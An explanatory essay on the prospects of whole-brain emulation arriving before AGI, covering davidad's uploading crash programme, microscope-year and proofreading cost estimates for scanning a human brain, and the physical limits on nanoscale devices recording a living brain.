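Hanson expected AI progress to be slow all along. Randal Koene, who works on emulation at the Carboncopies Foundation, makes a case that allows for rapid AI progress now. Koene (2024), in *A reason to hedge on whole-brain emulation for AGI*, starts from an essay by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. Aschenbrenner expected "effective compute", which combines computing power with improvements in algorithms, to grow about 100,000-fold in four years and more than ten-billion-fold over the 2020s. Under Moore's law, the long-running trend in computer chips, chips improved by a factor of ten to thirty per decade at best.

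Growth like that can't last, because much of it comes from changes that developers can make only once. Companies can raise spending from millions of dollars to hundreds of billions, but a single computing cluster costing about $1 trillion would approach the limits of what an economy can afford. They can also replace general-purpose chips with specialised ones and hire most of the world's suitable researchers. Aschenbrenner thinks progress would be several times slower after the early 2030s. He concludes that AGI will probably come this decade, and that if it doesn't, it may take much longer.

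Koene thinks people should pay more attention to the second possibility. If clusters costing $100 billion to $1 trillion don't produce AGI, scaling up further would probably cost more than hiring human researchers to do the same work. AI developers would then need new ideas, and some might have to come from the brain. He argues for studying the whole brain because its regions use different methods and together achieve things that none could alone. He also wants detailed models of real circuits, built from scans of particular brains, so that researchers can follow one thought from beginning to end and check what causes what.

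AI hasn't stalled, but Aschenbrenner's window runs into the early 2030s, so Koene's scenario is still possible. A stall would give emulation more time, but emulation might still not come first. Koene mainly wants to learn the brain's methods in order to build AGI, and the result might be the brain-inspired AI that Bostrom expected to come first. Koene's argument therefore supports funding emulation research much more strongly than it supports the prediction that emulation will come first.

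### Davidad's crash programme

David Dalrymple, known online as davidad, proposed spending enormous sums to achieve whole-brain emulation before AGI. He presented the plan at the Foresight Institute's workshop in Oxfordshire in May 2023, assuming that AGI was about ten years away. Later that year he discussed it with Sandberg, the researcher Lisa Thiergart and others in *Does davidad's uploading moonshot work?* (2023), a dialogue on the forum LessWrong. He thought the plan might produce human uploads before 2040 if it had unlimited funding.

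Technicians would slice a preserved brain, swell the slices in a gel to eleven times their original width, attach fluorescent labels to important proteins and photograph the slices under microscopes. Other researchers would record the activity of living brain slices and organoids (small clumps of human neurons grown in a laboratory). They would then scan the same tissue and train an AI system to predict the recorded activity from the scan. If that system became accurate enough, they could use it to turn the scan of a whole brain into a working model.

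In the dialogue, Dalrymple worked out how many microscopes this would take. The brain and spinal cord have a volume of about 1,400 cubic centimetres. Swelling tissue elevenfold in each direction multiplies its volume by $11^3$, or 1,331, which gives about 1.9 cubic metres. One microscope covers about $10^{-14}$ cubic metres a second, so the job takes

$$\frac{1.9}{10^{-14}} = 1.9 \times 10^{14}\ \text{microscope-seconds}.$$

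Ten years is about $3 \times 10^{8}$ seconds, so finishing within a decade would take roughly 600,000 microscopes. At $200,000 each, they would cost $120 billion, not counting research or running costs. Mass production could lower the price considerably, and Dalrymple thought X-ray imaging might reduce the equipment cost to $3 billion if it could capture enough detail.

Estimates this early vary widely. At the same workshop, Robert McIntyre of Nectome, a brain-preservation company, said a team could scan every synapse in a brain within a year for less than $100 million, while Dalrymple's figure is over a thousand times higher.

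Dalrymple thought the main obstacle was labeling proteins, not microscopy. People react within a fraction of a second, which is too fast for chemicals to spread far through the brain, so he reasoned that rapid thought must depend on electrical signals across cell membranes and on chemicals crossing the gaps at synapses. Proteins in the membranes control those signals, and there are probably dozens of importantly different kinds. A scan would have to show how many of each kind are at each location, and no one yet knows how to label enough kinds at once. Dalrymple put the chance that this would block the project at about 70%. The job would be far easier if a neuron's shape revealed its proteins, but he thought that unlikely because learning changes the proteins at synapses.

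Another participant worried more about the whole research process. Teams would have to repeatedly scan some tissue, simulate it, compare the simulation with living tissue and work out why the two disagreed. The cause could be the software, the scan, the recording or some part of the biology that nobody had thought to measure. With so many adjustable numbers, a bad model might also fit the data well. Dalrymple replied that teams could practise on organoids, which are small enough to record completely while alive. But organoids have no behaviour, so researchers can check only their patterns of activity. With a worm, they could test whether the upload remembers where the original learned to find food.

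Readers of the dialogue disputed the argument from speed because much of what people value in thinking takes minutes or weeks, long enough for slower chemistry to affect it. In the roundworm, for instance, some learning happens over several hours through signalling between proteins inside individual neurons. One reader wanted to see a finished worm emulation before anyone moved on to larger brains. Another doubted that computers could run human uploads by 2040 even if the scanning worked.

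The most damaging objection was that uploads would be unable to learn or form new memories, which Dalrymple accepted was probably true of uploads made by any process he knew of. A reader replied that an upload of a great physicist would then know a lot of physics but lack the ability to build on it, which is what makes the physicist valuable. Others suggested that such an upload could still do reasoning that was too hard for GPT-4, the leading model at the time, such as solving International Mathematical Olympiad problems. That advantage has shrunk now that AI solves difficult mathematical problems too.

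When asked how he would begin with $1 billion, Dalrymple listed experiments on protein labels, organoids with a variety of human cells, a machine-learning team, a few microscopes and the completion of the worm upload. Most of this is basic research, which money can speed up only so much. He also said he was no longer pursuing uploading, partly because he didn't think it would save the world even if the uploads could learn.

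### Wanting emulation to come first

"Save the world" refers to the programme's motive. Many people who worry that AGI will escape human control would prefer emulation to arrive first, and Carl Shulman and Anna Salamon, among others, have argued that this would be safer. An emulation copied from a person might keep that person's values, and people have long experience of how human minds go wrong. Emulated safety researchers could also run faster than their originals and might finish their work before AGI arrived.

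A slightly inaccurate emulation might behave in ways no human would, and the person it was copied from might not be trustworthy. One reader of the LessWrong dialogue guessed that even with a hundred years to work, researchers no smarter than today's would settle on a solution that seemed plausible but failed.

The belief that emulation would be much safer than AGI can change which comes first only by attracting money and researchers to emulation. According to the executive summary of Foresight Institute's workshop report, pursuing emulation for safety makes sense only if AGI won't arrive very soon, a concerted effort could speed up emulation a great deal, and that effort wouldn't create new dangers. People who call for a crash programme usually do so because they expect AGI to come first without one. At emulation's present level of funding, it would take more than a thousand years to pay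 for Dalrymple's microscopes.

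## Scanning a preserved human brain

Dalrymple's plan is a form of destructive scanning, the method used to make every complete wiring diagram of a brain so far. The Janelia Research Campus and Google mapped a male fruit fly's brain this way and found more than 300 million connections, according to International Business Times' *Scientists Complete Second Full Map Of Fruit Fly Brain*. Nobody has yet mapped a whole mouse brain, which has roughly 10,000 times the volume of a fly's.

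### From a brain to a wiring diagram

Technicians first have to stop the tissue from decaying. In animal experiments, they pump chemicals through the brain as the animal dies, which preserves its structure, and then remove it. For electron microscopy, they also stain it with heavy metals such as osmium, which make the cell membranes stand out. Researchers can now stain a whole mouse brain evenly, as Collins, Huffman and Koene (2024) explain in *Comparative prospects of imaging methods for whole-brain mammalian connectomics*. They have to cut larger brains into pieces before staining, because chemicals spread slowly through tissue. Slabs about a millimetre thick work well, but cutting them cleanly gets harder as brains get bigger.

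Electron microscopes usually need much thinner slices, 30 to 100 nanometres thick. One automated system cuts more than 4,000 slices a day and collects them on tape. Each slice is about a millimetre square, so the system cuts only 0.16 cubic millimetres of brain a day and would take nearly nine years to cut a mouse brain. Collins and colleagues calculate that 200 machines cutting larger slices would still need more than 11 years for a human brain. Some microscopes avoid handling slices by photographing the surface of a block, shaving off a thin layer and photographing the new surface.

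The images have to show the thinnest axons, the fibres that carry a neuron's signals to other cells, which are about 50 nanometres wide. They also have to show the gap between two neurons at a synapse, which is 20 to 30 nanometres wide. Researchers therefore want each voxel, the three-dimensional equivalent of a pixel, to measure about 10 to 20 nanometres a side. At 10 nanometres, an image of a whole human brain would contain about $1.2 \times 10^{21}$ voxels.

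Software then aligns the images and identifies which voxels belong to the same neuron. People once did this by hand. Gerry Rubin of Janelia, who arrived in 1971 as a student at the laboratory that mapped the roundworm, told International Business Times that his colleagues there had bought a giant computer for the job. After about two years they realised it was nowhere near powerful enough and went back to photographic prints and coloured markers. Today one AI model fills in the tissue missing at the seams between blocks, and another traces the neurons.

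The software sometimes breaks one neuron into several pieces or joins pieces of different neurons together. Even rare mistakes add up. An axon crosses 50,000 images per millimetre if the images are 20 nanometres apart, so a program that lost track of an axon only once in 50,000 images would still make about one mistake per millimetre, and many axons in a human brain are centimetres long. Proofreaders find and correct these mistakes. Schons estimates that this takes 20 to 30 minutes for a fruit fly neuron and 40 hours or more for a mouse neuron, which is bigger and has more branches.

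Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that the raw images of one human brain would fill 2 to 2.8 zettabytes, about a seventh of the world's digital storage in 2025. But researchers have compressed electron microscope images 128-fold without making the neurons harder to trace. The same compression would reduce the total to around 20 exabytes, which a few very large data centres could hold. A year-long scan would also stay within the data rates that Google has reached inside its own data centres. Storage would be expensive, but it probably wouldn't stop the project.

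### Electron, expansion and X-ray microscopes

Electron microscopes produced all the complete maps, and they can see much finer detail than the job requires. The fastest commercial model scans with 91 beams and reaches 3.6 billion voxels a second in short bursts, but Zanichelli and colleagues expect it to average only 100 to 200 million a second over months of use, including downtime and sample changes. The greyscale images show a synapse's size and shape but very little about which receptor molecules it contains, and that information may be essential for turning the scan into a working model.

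Expansion microscopy, the technique in Dalrymple's plan, enlarges tissue so that ordinary light microscopes, which can't separate objects closer than about 250 nanometres, can show finer detail. Technicians soak the tissue in a gel, break down the structures that hold it together and add water, which makes the gel swell in every direction. Routine methods enlarge tissue between 4 and 16 times in each dimension. A human brain enlarged 16 times in each dimension would have a volume of about five cubic metres.

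Tavakoli and colleagues showed in 2025 that this works well enough to trace every neuron in a sample. Using a method called LICONN, they expanded a piece of mouse cortex about 16-fold and imaged it with a standard microscope, resolving details of about 20 nanometres across and 50 nanometres in depth. Fluorescent labels showed which synapses excite the next neuron and which inhibit it, as well as gap junctions, the direct electrical connections between cells that electron microscopes usually miss. Another team has labelled more than 20 proteins in one specimen by staining it repeatedly.

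The sample was only about a thousandth of a cubic millimetre, though. Nobody has a reliable way to cut a large brain into blocks for expansion without losing tissue at the cuts. Cutting before expansion requires a supporting material that won't interfere with the swelling, and cutting afterwards means slicing through soft gel. The gel can also stretch unevenly or tear. Collins and colleagues think researchers can solve these problems, and point out that expansion needs far fewer cuts than electron microscopy.

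X-rays pass through much thicker tissue, so technicians would cut fewer slices and risk losing fewer of them. In one experiment, X-rays resolved details finer than 40 nanometres, enough to make out single synapses. But the method is too slow for whole brains at that resolution, strong X-rays damage the sample, and the best sources are synchrotrons, large particle accelerators with long waiting lists. X-ray images also usually depend on heavy-metal stains, so, like electron microscope images, they show little molecular detail.

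SYNAPSE, a group that coordinates about ten synchrotrons, plans to X-ray an entire human brain at a resolution of 300 nanometres. This could be the first scan of a whole human brain to show individual cells. The group has reached a speed of one cubic millimetre a minute, at which a human brain would take a little over two years. The scan would count as neuron-level, but it would miss the synapses, and the group has no plans to scan finely enough to show them. A scan with 15-nanometre voxels would need 8,000 times as many voxels.

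### Counting microscope-years

A microscope-year is the work that one microscope does by running for a year without a break. For electron microscopy, the calculation starts with a mouse brain of 500 cubic millimetres, which contains $5 \times 10^{17}$ voxels at 10 nanometres. At 200 million voxels a second, it takes

$$\frac{5 \times 10^{17}}{2 \times 10^{8}} = 2.5 \times 10^{9}\ \text{seconds} \approx 80\ \text{years}.$$

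Twenty microscopes could therefore finish in four years, a projection based on the machines' speed. A human brain has about 2,400 times the volume, so it would need about 190,000 microscope-years.

LICONN imaged its thousandth of a cubic millimetre in 6.5 hours. At that pace, one microscope would cover about 1.3 cubic millimetres a year. A human brain is about 1.2 million cubic millimetres, so scanning one would take roughly 900,000 microscope-years. Dalrymple's 600,000 microscopes would provide 6 million microscope-years in a decade.

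The microscope in the LICONN experiment recorded about 17 million voxels a second. A light-sheet microscope called ExA-SPIM, which illuminates a whole thin layer of tissue at once, has reached 946 million, or 56 times as fast. That speed would cut the job to about 16,000 microscope-years, but ExA-SPIM reached it with much larger voxels. Collins and colleagues calculate that even if the tissue were expanded to 24 times its natural width, each voxel would cover about 42 by 42 by 104 nanometres of brain, which is probably too coarse. The figure of 16,000 therefore assumes a microscope with ExA-SPIM's speed and LICONN's resolution, which nobody has built.

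Collins and colleagues reach a similar figure with a different method. They first consider a light-sheet microscope that images the top layer of a gel, dissolves that layer with ultraviolet light and then images the next. Its voxels are small enough that expanding the tissue 4.5-fold might be sufficient, in which case scanning a human brain would take about 11,000 microscope-years. But they estimate 373,000 and 545,000 microscope-years for two other fast microscopes used with 24-fold expansion. The volume of gel grows with the cube of the expansion, so tissue expanded 24-fold takes up about 150 times as much space as tissue expanded 4.5-fold.

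| Method | Basis | Microscope-years for a human brain | Price of one microscope |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electron, 61 beams | Speed achieved on a cubic millimetre of human cortex | 1,050,000 | $4 million |
| Electron, single deflected beam | Projected | 333,000 | $500,000 |
| Electron, 91 beams | Projected | 190,000 | about $10 million |
| Expansion, standard microscope | Speed achieved on a thousandth of a cubic millimetre of mouse cortex | 900,000 | about $500,000 |
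| Expansion, 56 times faster | Hypothetical | 16,000 | $175,000–250,000 |
| Expansion, dissolving layers | Hypothetical | 11,000 | $300,000 |

The two methods that have produced traceable images of brain tissue at the speeds shown would each need around a million microscope-years. All the smaller estimates depend on machines or combinations that nobody has used for a scan of this size.

These figures also cover only one pass over the tissue. A light microscope can usually distinguish four to six labels at a time, so if an emulation required the positions of 20 proteins, scanning might take five passes, increasing the total from 16,000 microscope-years to 80,000.

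### The cost of proofreading

These imaging problems used to look minor next to proofreading. The Wellcome Trust estimated in 2023 that proofreading a mouse brain would cost dozens of times as much as imaging it, and that the whole project might take 17 years. According to Mineault and colleagues, proofreading would take 300,000 to 1 million person-years and use more than 97% of the budget. Proofreading the adult fruit fly brain took about 33 person-years.

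Human tissue is no easier. In 2024 Shapson-Coe and colleagues published a scan of about one cubic millimetre of human cortex, removed during epilepsy surgery. Software found about 16,000 cells and 150 million synapses, but experts spent more than 3.5 hours correcting each neuron they checked, and the first release contained only 104 corrected cells. At that pace, correcting the 86 billion neurons in a human brain would take 300 billion hours, or a year's work from 150 million people. The real total would probably be higher, because the sample was only 0.17 millimetres thick and most of its long axons were cut off at the edge.

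Google's PATHFINDER, an AI system released in 2025, changed the estimate for the mouse. It generates many ways to join neuron fragments, and a separate model checks whether each result has a plausible shape. That model was trained on thousands of neurons that people had already checked, so it can reject, for example, a join that gives an axon an impossible bend. On high-quality electron microscope images, PATHFINDER let proofreaders check 84 times as much tissue.

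Schons gives PATHFINDER's speed as 67,200 cubic micrometres an hour, which implies about 800 for the earlier methods. Proofreading a mouse brain would take about 310,000 person-years at the earlier speed, which agrees with the low end of the Wellcome range, and about 3,700 with PATHFINDER. Outsourced proofreaders earn around $10 an hour, so the cost would fall from billions of dollars to about $75 million.

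The same calculation for a human brain gives about 9 million person-years and $180 billion. PATHFINDER therefore makes a mouse brain feasible for a large research programme, but a human brain would need another improvement of about a hundredfold. That is plausible, because every neuron people correct becomes training data for the next model, and another program, RoboEM, has corrected tracing errors about as accurately as paid annotators at an estimated one four-hundredth of the cost.

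E11 Bio, a research non-profit, is trying to make neurons easier to tell apart. Its researchers inject viruses that make neurons produce random combinations of 18 proteins. They then expand the tissue fivefold and stain it in several rounds, so that each neuron appears with its own colour barcode. If a slice is missing, software can look for the same barcode on the other side of the gap. In about a hundredth of a cubic millimetre of mouse hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times as accurate as with a single colour, and the software could match pieces of neurons hundreds of micrometres apart.

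Eighteen proteins that are each either present or absent give about 262,000 combinations, so hundreds of neurons in a mouse brain would share each barcode. Software can often tell neurons with the same barcode apart by their location. A human brain would need more proteins. Zanichelli and colleagues estimate that with 25, about 10 million of its 80 billion neurons would still share a barcode with a neuron they connect to, which may be a tolerable error rate.

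Getting the barcodes into the neurons is harder. One of the better viruses for injection into the bloodstream reaches only 5–20% of brain cells, and an emulation needs nearly all of them. The proteins must also fill each neuron evenly, out to its furthest branches. Only living cells can make the proteins, so a human donor would have to receive gene therapy throughout the brain before death. PATHFINDER does not require gene therapy, so software is the more promising route for a brain that is already preserved.

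### The mouse and zebrafish projects

The largest piece of mouse brain with a detailed wiring map is a cubic millimetre of visual cortex. More than 150 scientists worked on it for seven years, cutting it into about 25,000 slices and identifying 523 million synapses. Software traced all of the roughly 120,000 neurons in the sample, but by January 2025 people had proofread only about 1,700 axons. *Cientistas revelam o mapa mais detalhado do cérebro de um mamífero*, a 2025 report in the Brazilian magazine Superinteressante, says that the scientists mapped every neuron, which is true only of the software tracing.

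The next step is to map volumes ten times larger. In 2023 the US National Institutes of Health (NIH) began a five-year, $150 million programme to develop the tools for mapping a whole mouse brain. A Harvard-led team is working on 10 cubic millimetres of the hippocampus. A change in the agency's priorities in early 2025 appears to have hurt the team's NIH funding, but the work seemed to be continuing without that money in the autumn. The Allen Institute in Seattle plans to image up to 10 cubic millimetres elsewhere in the brain with two 91-beam microscopes. Zanichelli and colleagues think that imaging a whole mouse brain on the same five-year schedule would take 40 to 50 such microscopes. That is 200–250 microscope-years, about three times the 80 expected from the machines' speed.

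The programme as a whole aims to scan about a thirtieth of a mouse brain by 2028 and to have the infrastructure for a complete map by 2033. Schons is more optimistic. He thinks expansion microscopy, barcodes and PATHFINDER together offer a way to map a whole mouse brain in about five years for $100 million.

A larval zebrafish will probably come first. Its brain has only about 100,000 neurons and is transparent, so researchers can observe activity in nearly all of it. A team from Harvard, Janelia and Google recorded about 70,000 neurons in one larva while it responded to moving patterns and flashes of light, then scanned the same animal with an electron microscope. In early 2026, Schons reported that the team was still proofreading the map and expected to finish it that year. The project had cost more than $10 million since 2019, but mapping later fish should be much cheaper.

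### Why the cost estimates differ so much

Published figures and simple calculations for one human brain range from $59 trillion to less than $1 billion.

| Cost of a human brain | What the figure covers | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|
| $20–59 trillion | The whole job | People proofread at the speeds of 2023 |
| About $100 billion | The whole job, for the first brain | Software does nearly all the proofreading |
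| About $4 billion | Microscopes only | A year-long scan with 16,000 fast expansion microscopes |
| Less than $1 billion | The whole job | Barcodes replace proofreading, and reading them becomes much cheaper |

Mineault and colleagues got the highest estimate by scaling up Wellcome's mouse figures by brain volume. Nearly all of that estimate is the cost of proofreading. Scaling up only the imaging costs gives $480–720 billion, so automating proofreading alone would reduce the total by a factor of about 40 to 80.

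Schons assumes this automation will happen. A first mouse brain might then cost a few hundred million dollars at most, and he multiplies by about 1,000 to reach roughly $100 billion for a human one. Later human brains would cost tens of billions, because the microscopes would already exist. Scaling by brain volume instead would more than double his figures. He does not assume that microscopes or storage will get cheaper.

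The $4 billion figure covers only the purchase of 16,000 microscopes at $250,000 each. It leaves out staff, chemicals, computing and the cost of developing a microscope that doesn't yet exist. Storing the uncompressed images on hard disks would add about $2.3 billion at 2023 prices, according to Collins and colleagues, even with voxels of 18 nanometres.

*Compiling molecular ultrastructure into neural dynamics* (2026) collects rough hourly operating costs for each kind of microscope, which allow a more even comparison of the methods. A fast light-sheet microscope costs about $125 an hour, so 16,000 microscope-years would cost about $17 billion. The 91-beam electron microscope costs about $575 an hour, and its 190,000 microscope-years would cost nearly $1 trillion. The standard expansion microscope would also cost about $1 trillion, because it is cheap to run but very slow. These costs could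 be wrong by a factor of several. With the microscopes that researchers have already used for dense tracing, imaging alone would cost about as much as the largest technology companies spend on AI data centres over a year or more. Almost all the possible saving comes from a faster expansion microscope.

In the cheapest scenario Mineault and colleagues describe, barcodes make proofreading unnecessary, and mapping a mouse brain might cost only $7 million after a laboratory has spent $10 million on equipment. A human brain would cost about $17 billion, though a more efficient way to read the barcodes could make imaging another 20 times cheaper. They think a human wiring diagram could be possible within ten years for less than $1 billion. Collins and colleagues suggest, with great uncertainty, that expansion microscopy could produce one in 25 to 50 years, and they expect that electron microscopy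 won't be able to for a very long time.

The longer estimate is easier to defend because the cheap version depends on technology that has so far worked only in small samples or not at all. It needs barcodes in nearly every neuron of a living donor, a reliable way to cut and expand a large brain, and faster microscopes. Scanning a whole mouse brain would test most of this for less than a hundredth of the cost of scanning a human one.

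## Reading a living brain with nanoscale devices

Another proposal is to put nanoscale devices inside a living brain, where they could map its connections and record its neurons as they fire. Destructive scanning can't record this activity because it works on a dead brain. The person might also survive the process. Nobody has built devices that could do this, but people have been predicting them for decades.

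### Predictions of brain-scanning robots

Eric Drexler popularised nanotechnology in the 1980s with the idea of machines that would build and repair things molecule by molecule. The computer scientist Ralph Merkle considered how such machines might repair a preserved brain, and Freitas designed medical robots for living patients. According to *Human Brain/Cloud Interface* (Martins, Angelica and colleagues, 2019), which Freitas co-wrote, he was also the first to propose using these robots to monitor living neurons. Freitas and Merkle lead a collaboration that aims to build the first factory for making such robots from diamond-like materials.

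The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted dates for the idea. In an early interview, MIT Technology Review's *Intelligent Machines*, he said people kept telling him that scanners couldn't see enough detail, so he imagined putting the scanner inside the brain. Robots the size of blood cells would travel through every capillary and communicate over a wireless network.

In 2005 Kurzweil expected these robots to be scanning brains in the 2020s. He thought they would be good enough for uploading by the late 2020s and called the end of the 2030s a conservative date for a successful upload. By 2024 he expected robots to copy the data behind a living person's memories in the early 2040s, according to extracts in Live Forever Club's *The Singularity Is Nearer*. His date for scanning had slipped by about fifteen years between 2005 and 2024. He also predicted in Fortune's *Can we reverse engineer the brain*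 (2013) that similar devices would connect brains to the internet in the 2030s, which is a different and probably easier task than copying a brain.

Kurzweil's date for AI hardly changed. In 2005 he expected a machine to pass for human in conversation by 2029, and in 2024 he expected AI to be better than all humans at every skill by the same year, according to the book review *New Book*. So even Kurzweil, who is far more optimistic about nanorobots than most people, expects AI to come first by about a decade.

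Martins and colleagues wrote in 2019 that the technology might be ready in 20 to 30 years, or between 2039 and 2049. Martins was more cautious in the press release, *Heads in the cloud* (Neuroscience News), saying it could happen before the end of the century. One of the paper's authors worked for Kurzweil's company, and the paper's introduction opens with a quotation from him, so it isn't independent support for his dates.

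### A robot for every neuron

The 2019 paper is about linking brains to the internet. The link would require recording every neuron and synapse, which would also help with emulation. Doctors would inject three kinds of robot into the bloodstream. One kind would settle inside each neuron, near the start of the axon, where most of the neuron's electrical pulses, or spikes, begin. Another would settle in each glial (supporting) cell and relay data. The smallest kind would monitor the brain's 242 trillion synapses.

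The devices would first have to cross the blood-brain barrier, the tightly sealed lining of the brain's blood vessels. When researchers inject ordinary nanoparticles into a vein, at least 90% get stuck in other organs before reaching the brain. Martins and colleagues suggest that the devices could squeeze between the cells of the lining, as white blood cells do, or force their way through.

Moving inside neurons would be slow. The robots might have to stay below one micrometre a second to avoid damaging the cell, and at that speed it would take more than a day to travel ten centimetres along an axon. Some axons are also too narrow. The smallest robots would have a volume of half a cubic micrometre, so one would have to be a quarter of a millimetre long to fit inside an axon 50 nanometres wide. Some robots might therefore have to travel outside the cells.

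The whole fleet would take up a noticeable part of the brain. The volumes below are from the paper, except the one for transport robots, which is their number multiplied by their size.

| Equipment | Number | Total volume | Share of the brain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robots in neurons | 86 billion | 0.9 cm³ | 0.06% |
| Robots in glial cells | 85 billion | 0.8 cm³ | 0.06% |
| Robots at synapses | 24–242 trillion | 12–120 cm³ | 0.9–9% |
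| Transport robots | 1 trillion | 20 cm³ | 1.5% |
| Optical-fibre network | | 30 cm³ | 2% |

The lower figure for synapses assumes that each robot can monitor ten of them. Martins and colleagues treat 1–10% of an organ's volume as the safe limit and conclude that the synapse robots would just fit. But adding the fibres and all the transport robots would bring the total to about 5–13%, so the larger version would exceed that limit.

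### Space, heat and data for 86 billion neurons

A more modest system would record only spikes. *Physical Principles for Scalable Neural Recording* (Marblestone, Zamft et al., 2013) calculated what it would take to record from every neuron in a mouse brain a thousand times a second. It assumed that the equipment could displace at most 1% of the brain and warm it by at most 2 °C. The paper calls these limits first approximations, and nobody knows exactly how much foreign material a brain can tolerate.

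An electrode can't detect spikes from neurons more than about 130 micrometres away, because the signal fades into the background noise. Within that distance of an electrode in a mouse's cortex there are about 800 neurons, and the farther half of them are very faint. Claude Shannon's formula gives the most information that a noisy channel can carry:

$$C = B \log_2\left(1 + \frac{S}{N}\right)$$

Here $C$ is the capacity in bits per second, $B$ is the range of frequencies, and $S/N$ is the power of the signal divided by the power of the noise. For the 400 faint neurons, $B$ is 10,000 hertz and $S/N$ is about 16, so the electrode can carry about 40,000 bits a second. Reporting on each neuron every millisecond would take 400,000 bits a second. Compression might cut this to 20,000, because neurons are silent most of the time, but that leaves very little room for error. Marblestone and colleagues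 therefore put the realistic limit at about 100 neurons per electrode, and the software of the time could separate the signals of ten at most.

The same reasoning can be applied to a human brain with 86 billion neurons and a volume of 1,200 cubic centimetres. If each device records ten neurons, the job takes 8.6 billion devices. They can displace 12 cubic centimetres between them, so each can have a volume of

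$$\frac{12\ \text{cm}^3}{8.6 \times 10^{9}} \approx 1.4 \times 10^{-9}\ \text{cm}^3 = 1{,}400\ \mu\text{m}^3.$$

That is a cube about 11 micrometres wide, slightly wider than a red blood cell. It would have to contain a sensor, an amplifier, a transmitter and a power source.

At one bit per neuron per millisecond, the devices would produce

$$8.6 \times 10^{10} \times 1{,}000 = 8.6 \times 10^{13}\ \text{bits per second},$$

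or about half the capacity of a large transatlantic internet cable. The 2019 design would produce $5.5 \times 10^{16}$ bits a second, enough to fill about 345 such cables, because it records what happens at every synapse.

Heat is a bigger problem. Marblestone and colleagues calculate that a half-gram mouse brain can get rid of about 40 milliwatts of extra heat. Scaling by weight gives about 110 watts for a human brain. That is several times the power the brain itself uses, but blood carries a lot of heat away. The table multiplies their figures for a single recording channel, laser pulse or bit of data by the number of each that 86 billion neurons would require.

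| Technology | Heat in a human brain | Compared with the limit |
|---|---|---|
| Ideal amplifiers, ten neurons each | 520 W | 5 times |
| Realistic amplifiers, ten neurons each | 3,100–5,200 W | 30–45 times |
| Chips like those in radio-frequency tags | 6,700 W | 60 times |
| Laser pulses that make active neurons glow | 8,600 W | 80 times |
| A wireless brain implant from about 2013 | 21,500 W | 190 times |

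Better software would help, because a device that could tell 100 neurons apart would need only a tenth as many amplifiers per neuron. But even then, realistic amplifiers would produce several times too much heat.

### Getting power in and data out

A chip ten micrometres wide is too small to collect much power. If it used as much power as a radio-frequency tag, it would need light about 300 times as bright as direct sunlight. The chip could instead run on glucose from the blood, but glucose fuel cells would have to produce at least 10,000 times as much power for their size as existing ones do.

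Sending data out by radio is also impractical. Low-frequency radio waves pass through the brain but can't carry enough data, and tissue absorbs the higher frequencies that could. Adding transmitters doesn't help much, because they interfere with one another unless they are roughly a wavelength apart. At 10 gigahertz a wavelength is three centimetres, so only a few transmitters could work independently in a mouse's brain.

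Infrared light and ultrasound have much shorter wavelengths in tissue, so many more devices could transmit at once. Ultrasound at 10 megahertz has a wavelength of only 0.15 millimetres. Six centimetres of brain would weaken it about a thousandfold, which a sensitive receiver might handle. But half a centimetre of skull would weaken it about a hundred billion times. The receivers would therefore have to sit under the bone and send the data out some other way, perhaps through optical fibres.

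Devices could avoid sending data in real time by storing it. One proposal is a molecular "ticker tape", in which an enzyme copies a strand of DNA and makes more mistakes when the neuron is active. The pattern of mistakes would record the neuron's activity. Marblestone and colleagues think this is physically possible, but it would be hard to build and hard to time to the millisecond.

### What researchers can record now

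Zanichelli and colleagues report that electrode recordings have grown from a few hundred neurons at a time to several thousand since 2008. Researchers have recorded about a million mouse neurons optically, by giving the neurons a gene for a protein that glows when they are active and filming them through a microscope. But this works only near the surface of the brain or where surgeons have exposed deeper tissue, and about 20 images a second is too slow to capture the timing of individual spikes.

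Even very small brains are hard to record. According to Schons, nobody has recorded every neuron in the brain of an adult animal. The best recordings of the roundworm cover about half its 300 neurons, for a few minutes, while the worm is held still. When it crawls, its head moves too fast and its body bends too much for software to keep track of the cells.

Schons estimates that recording a whole human brain would take 17.2 trillion measurements a second, or 200 per neuron. Measuring a million neurons 20 times a second gives 20 million measurements a second, 860,000 times too few. In the 1980s, researchers managed about 1,000. If the number keeps growing at its average rate since then, reaching 17.2 trillion will take about another 55 years. This estimate is probably optimistic, because much of the past growth came from switching to optical methods, which can't record deep inside a human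 brain.

Electrodes can reach deeper, but the number of neurons they can record has grown more slowly. From the 1950s to 2013, the number that researchers could record with wired electrodes doubled about every seven years. Going from 5,000 neurons to the 86 billion in a human brain takes 24 doublings, or nearly 170 years at that rate. Progress has been faster since 2013, but even if the number doubled every three and a half years, it would take more than 80 years. Kurzweil's 2005 forecast assumed a much faster trend, with the resolution of brain scanning doubling every year.

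Wireless devices could break these trends. One proposed system, "neural dust", would consist of thousands of sensors, each 10 to 100 micrometres wide, scattered through the brain. A unit under the skull would power and read them with ultrasound, which could deliver over ten million times as much power to such small sensors as radio waves could.

Working devices have been larger. Researchers first recorded from living rats with a neural dust sensor in 2016. It was about three millimetres long, and they attached it to nerves and muscles outside the brain. In 2021 a team led from Brown University recorded from a rat's brain with 48 wireless chips, each about the size of a grain of salt. In 2025 a team led from Cornell described a light-powered implant that was 0.3 millimetres long and had worked in mice for a year. These devices are getting smaller quickly, but the Cornell implant is still nearly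 thirty times as long as the 11-micrometre cube, and nobody has a way to place billions of devices in a brain.

### Could better probes put emulation first?

In *The Prospects of Whole Brain Emulation within the next Half-Century*, Eth, Foust and Whale (2014) tried to judge whether emulation would be possible by 2063. They were especially uncertain about whether anyone would develop tiny probes that could collect large amounts of data from living brains, and whether the culture around emulation would be cooperative or competitive. They built four scenarios from these two uncertainties and thought the most likely outcome was that emulation would succeed and people would use it fairly cooperatively.

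Eth's later claim that emulation needs such probes is based on how neurons work. Besides adding up its inputs and firing, a neuron does some computing in its branches. Its synapses vary, and about 200 less common chemical messengers affect its behavior. Neurons also influence one another through electric fields and through chemicals that spread between cells. Since much of this happens at the nanoscale and may work differently in a dish, Eth thinks researchers will have to observe it in a living brain.

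Probes would help brain-inspired AI too, but Eth expects them to help emulation more. Suppose brain-inspired AI would otherwise arrive in 2060 and emulation in 2063. If probes brought brain-inspired AI forward by five years and emulation by ten, emulation would arrive in 2053, two years before brain-inspired AI. It would still come first overall only if AI built from scratch arrived after 2053. Eth, writing in 2017, was mainly interested in the race between emulation and brain-inspired AI. AI built from scratch has advanced so much since then that a ten-year gain for emulation might no longer matter.

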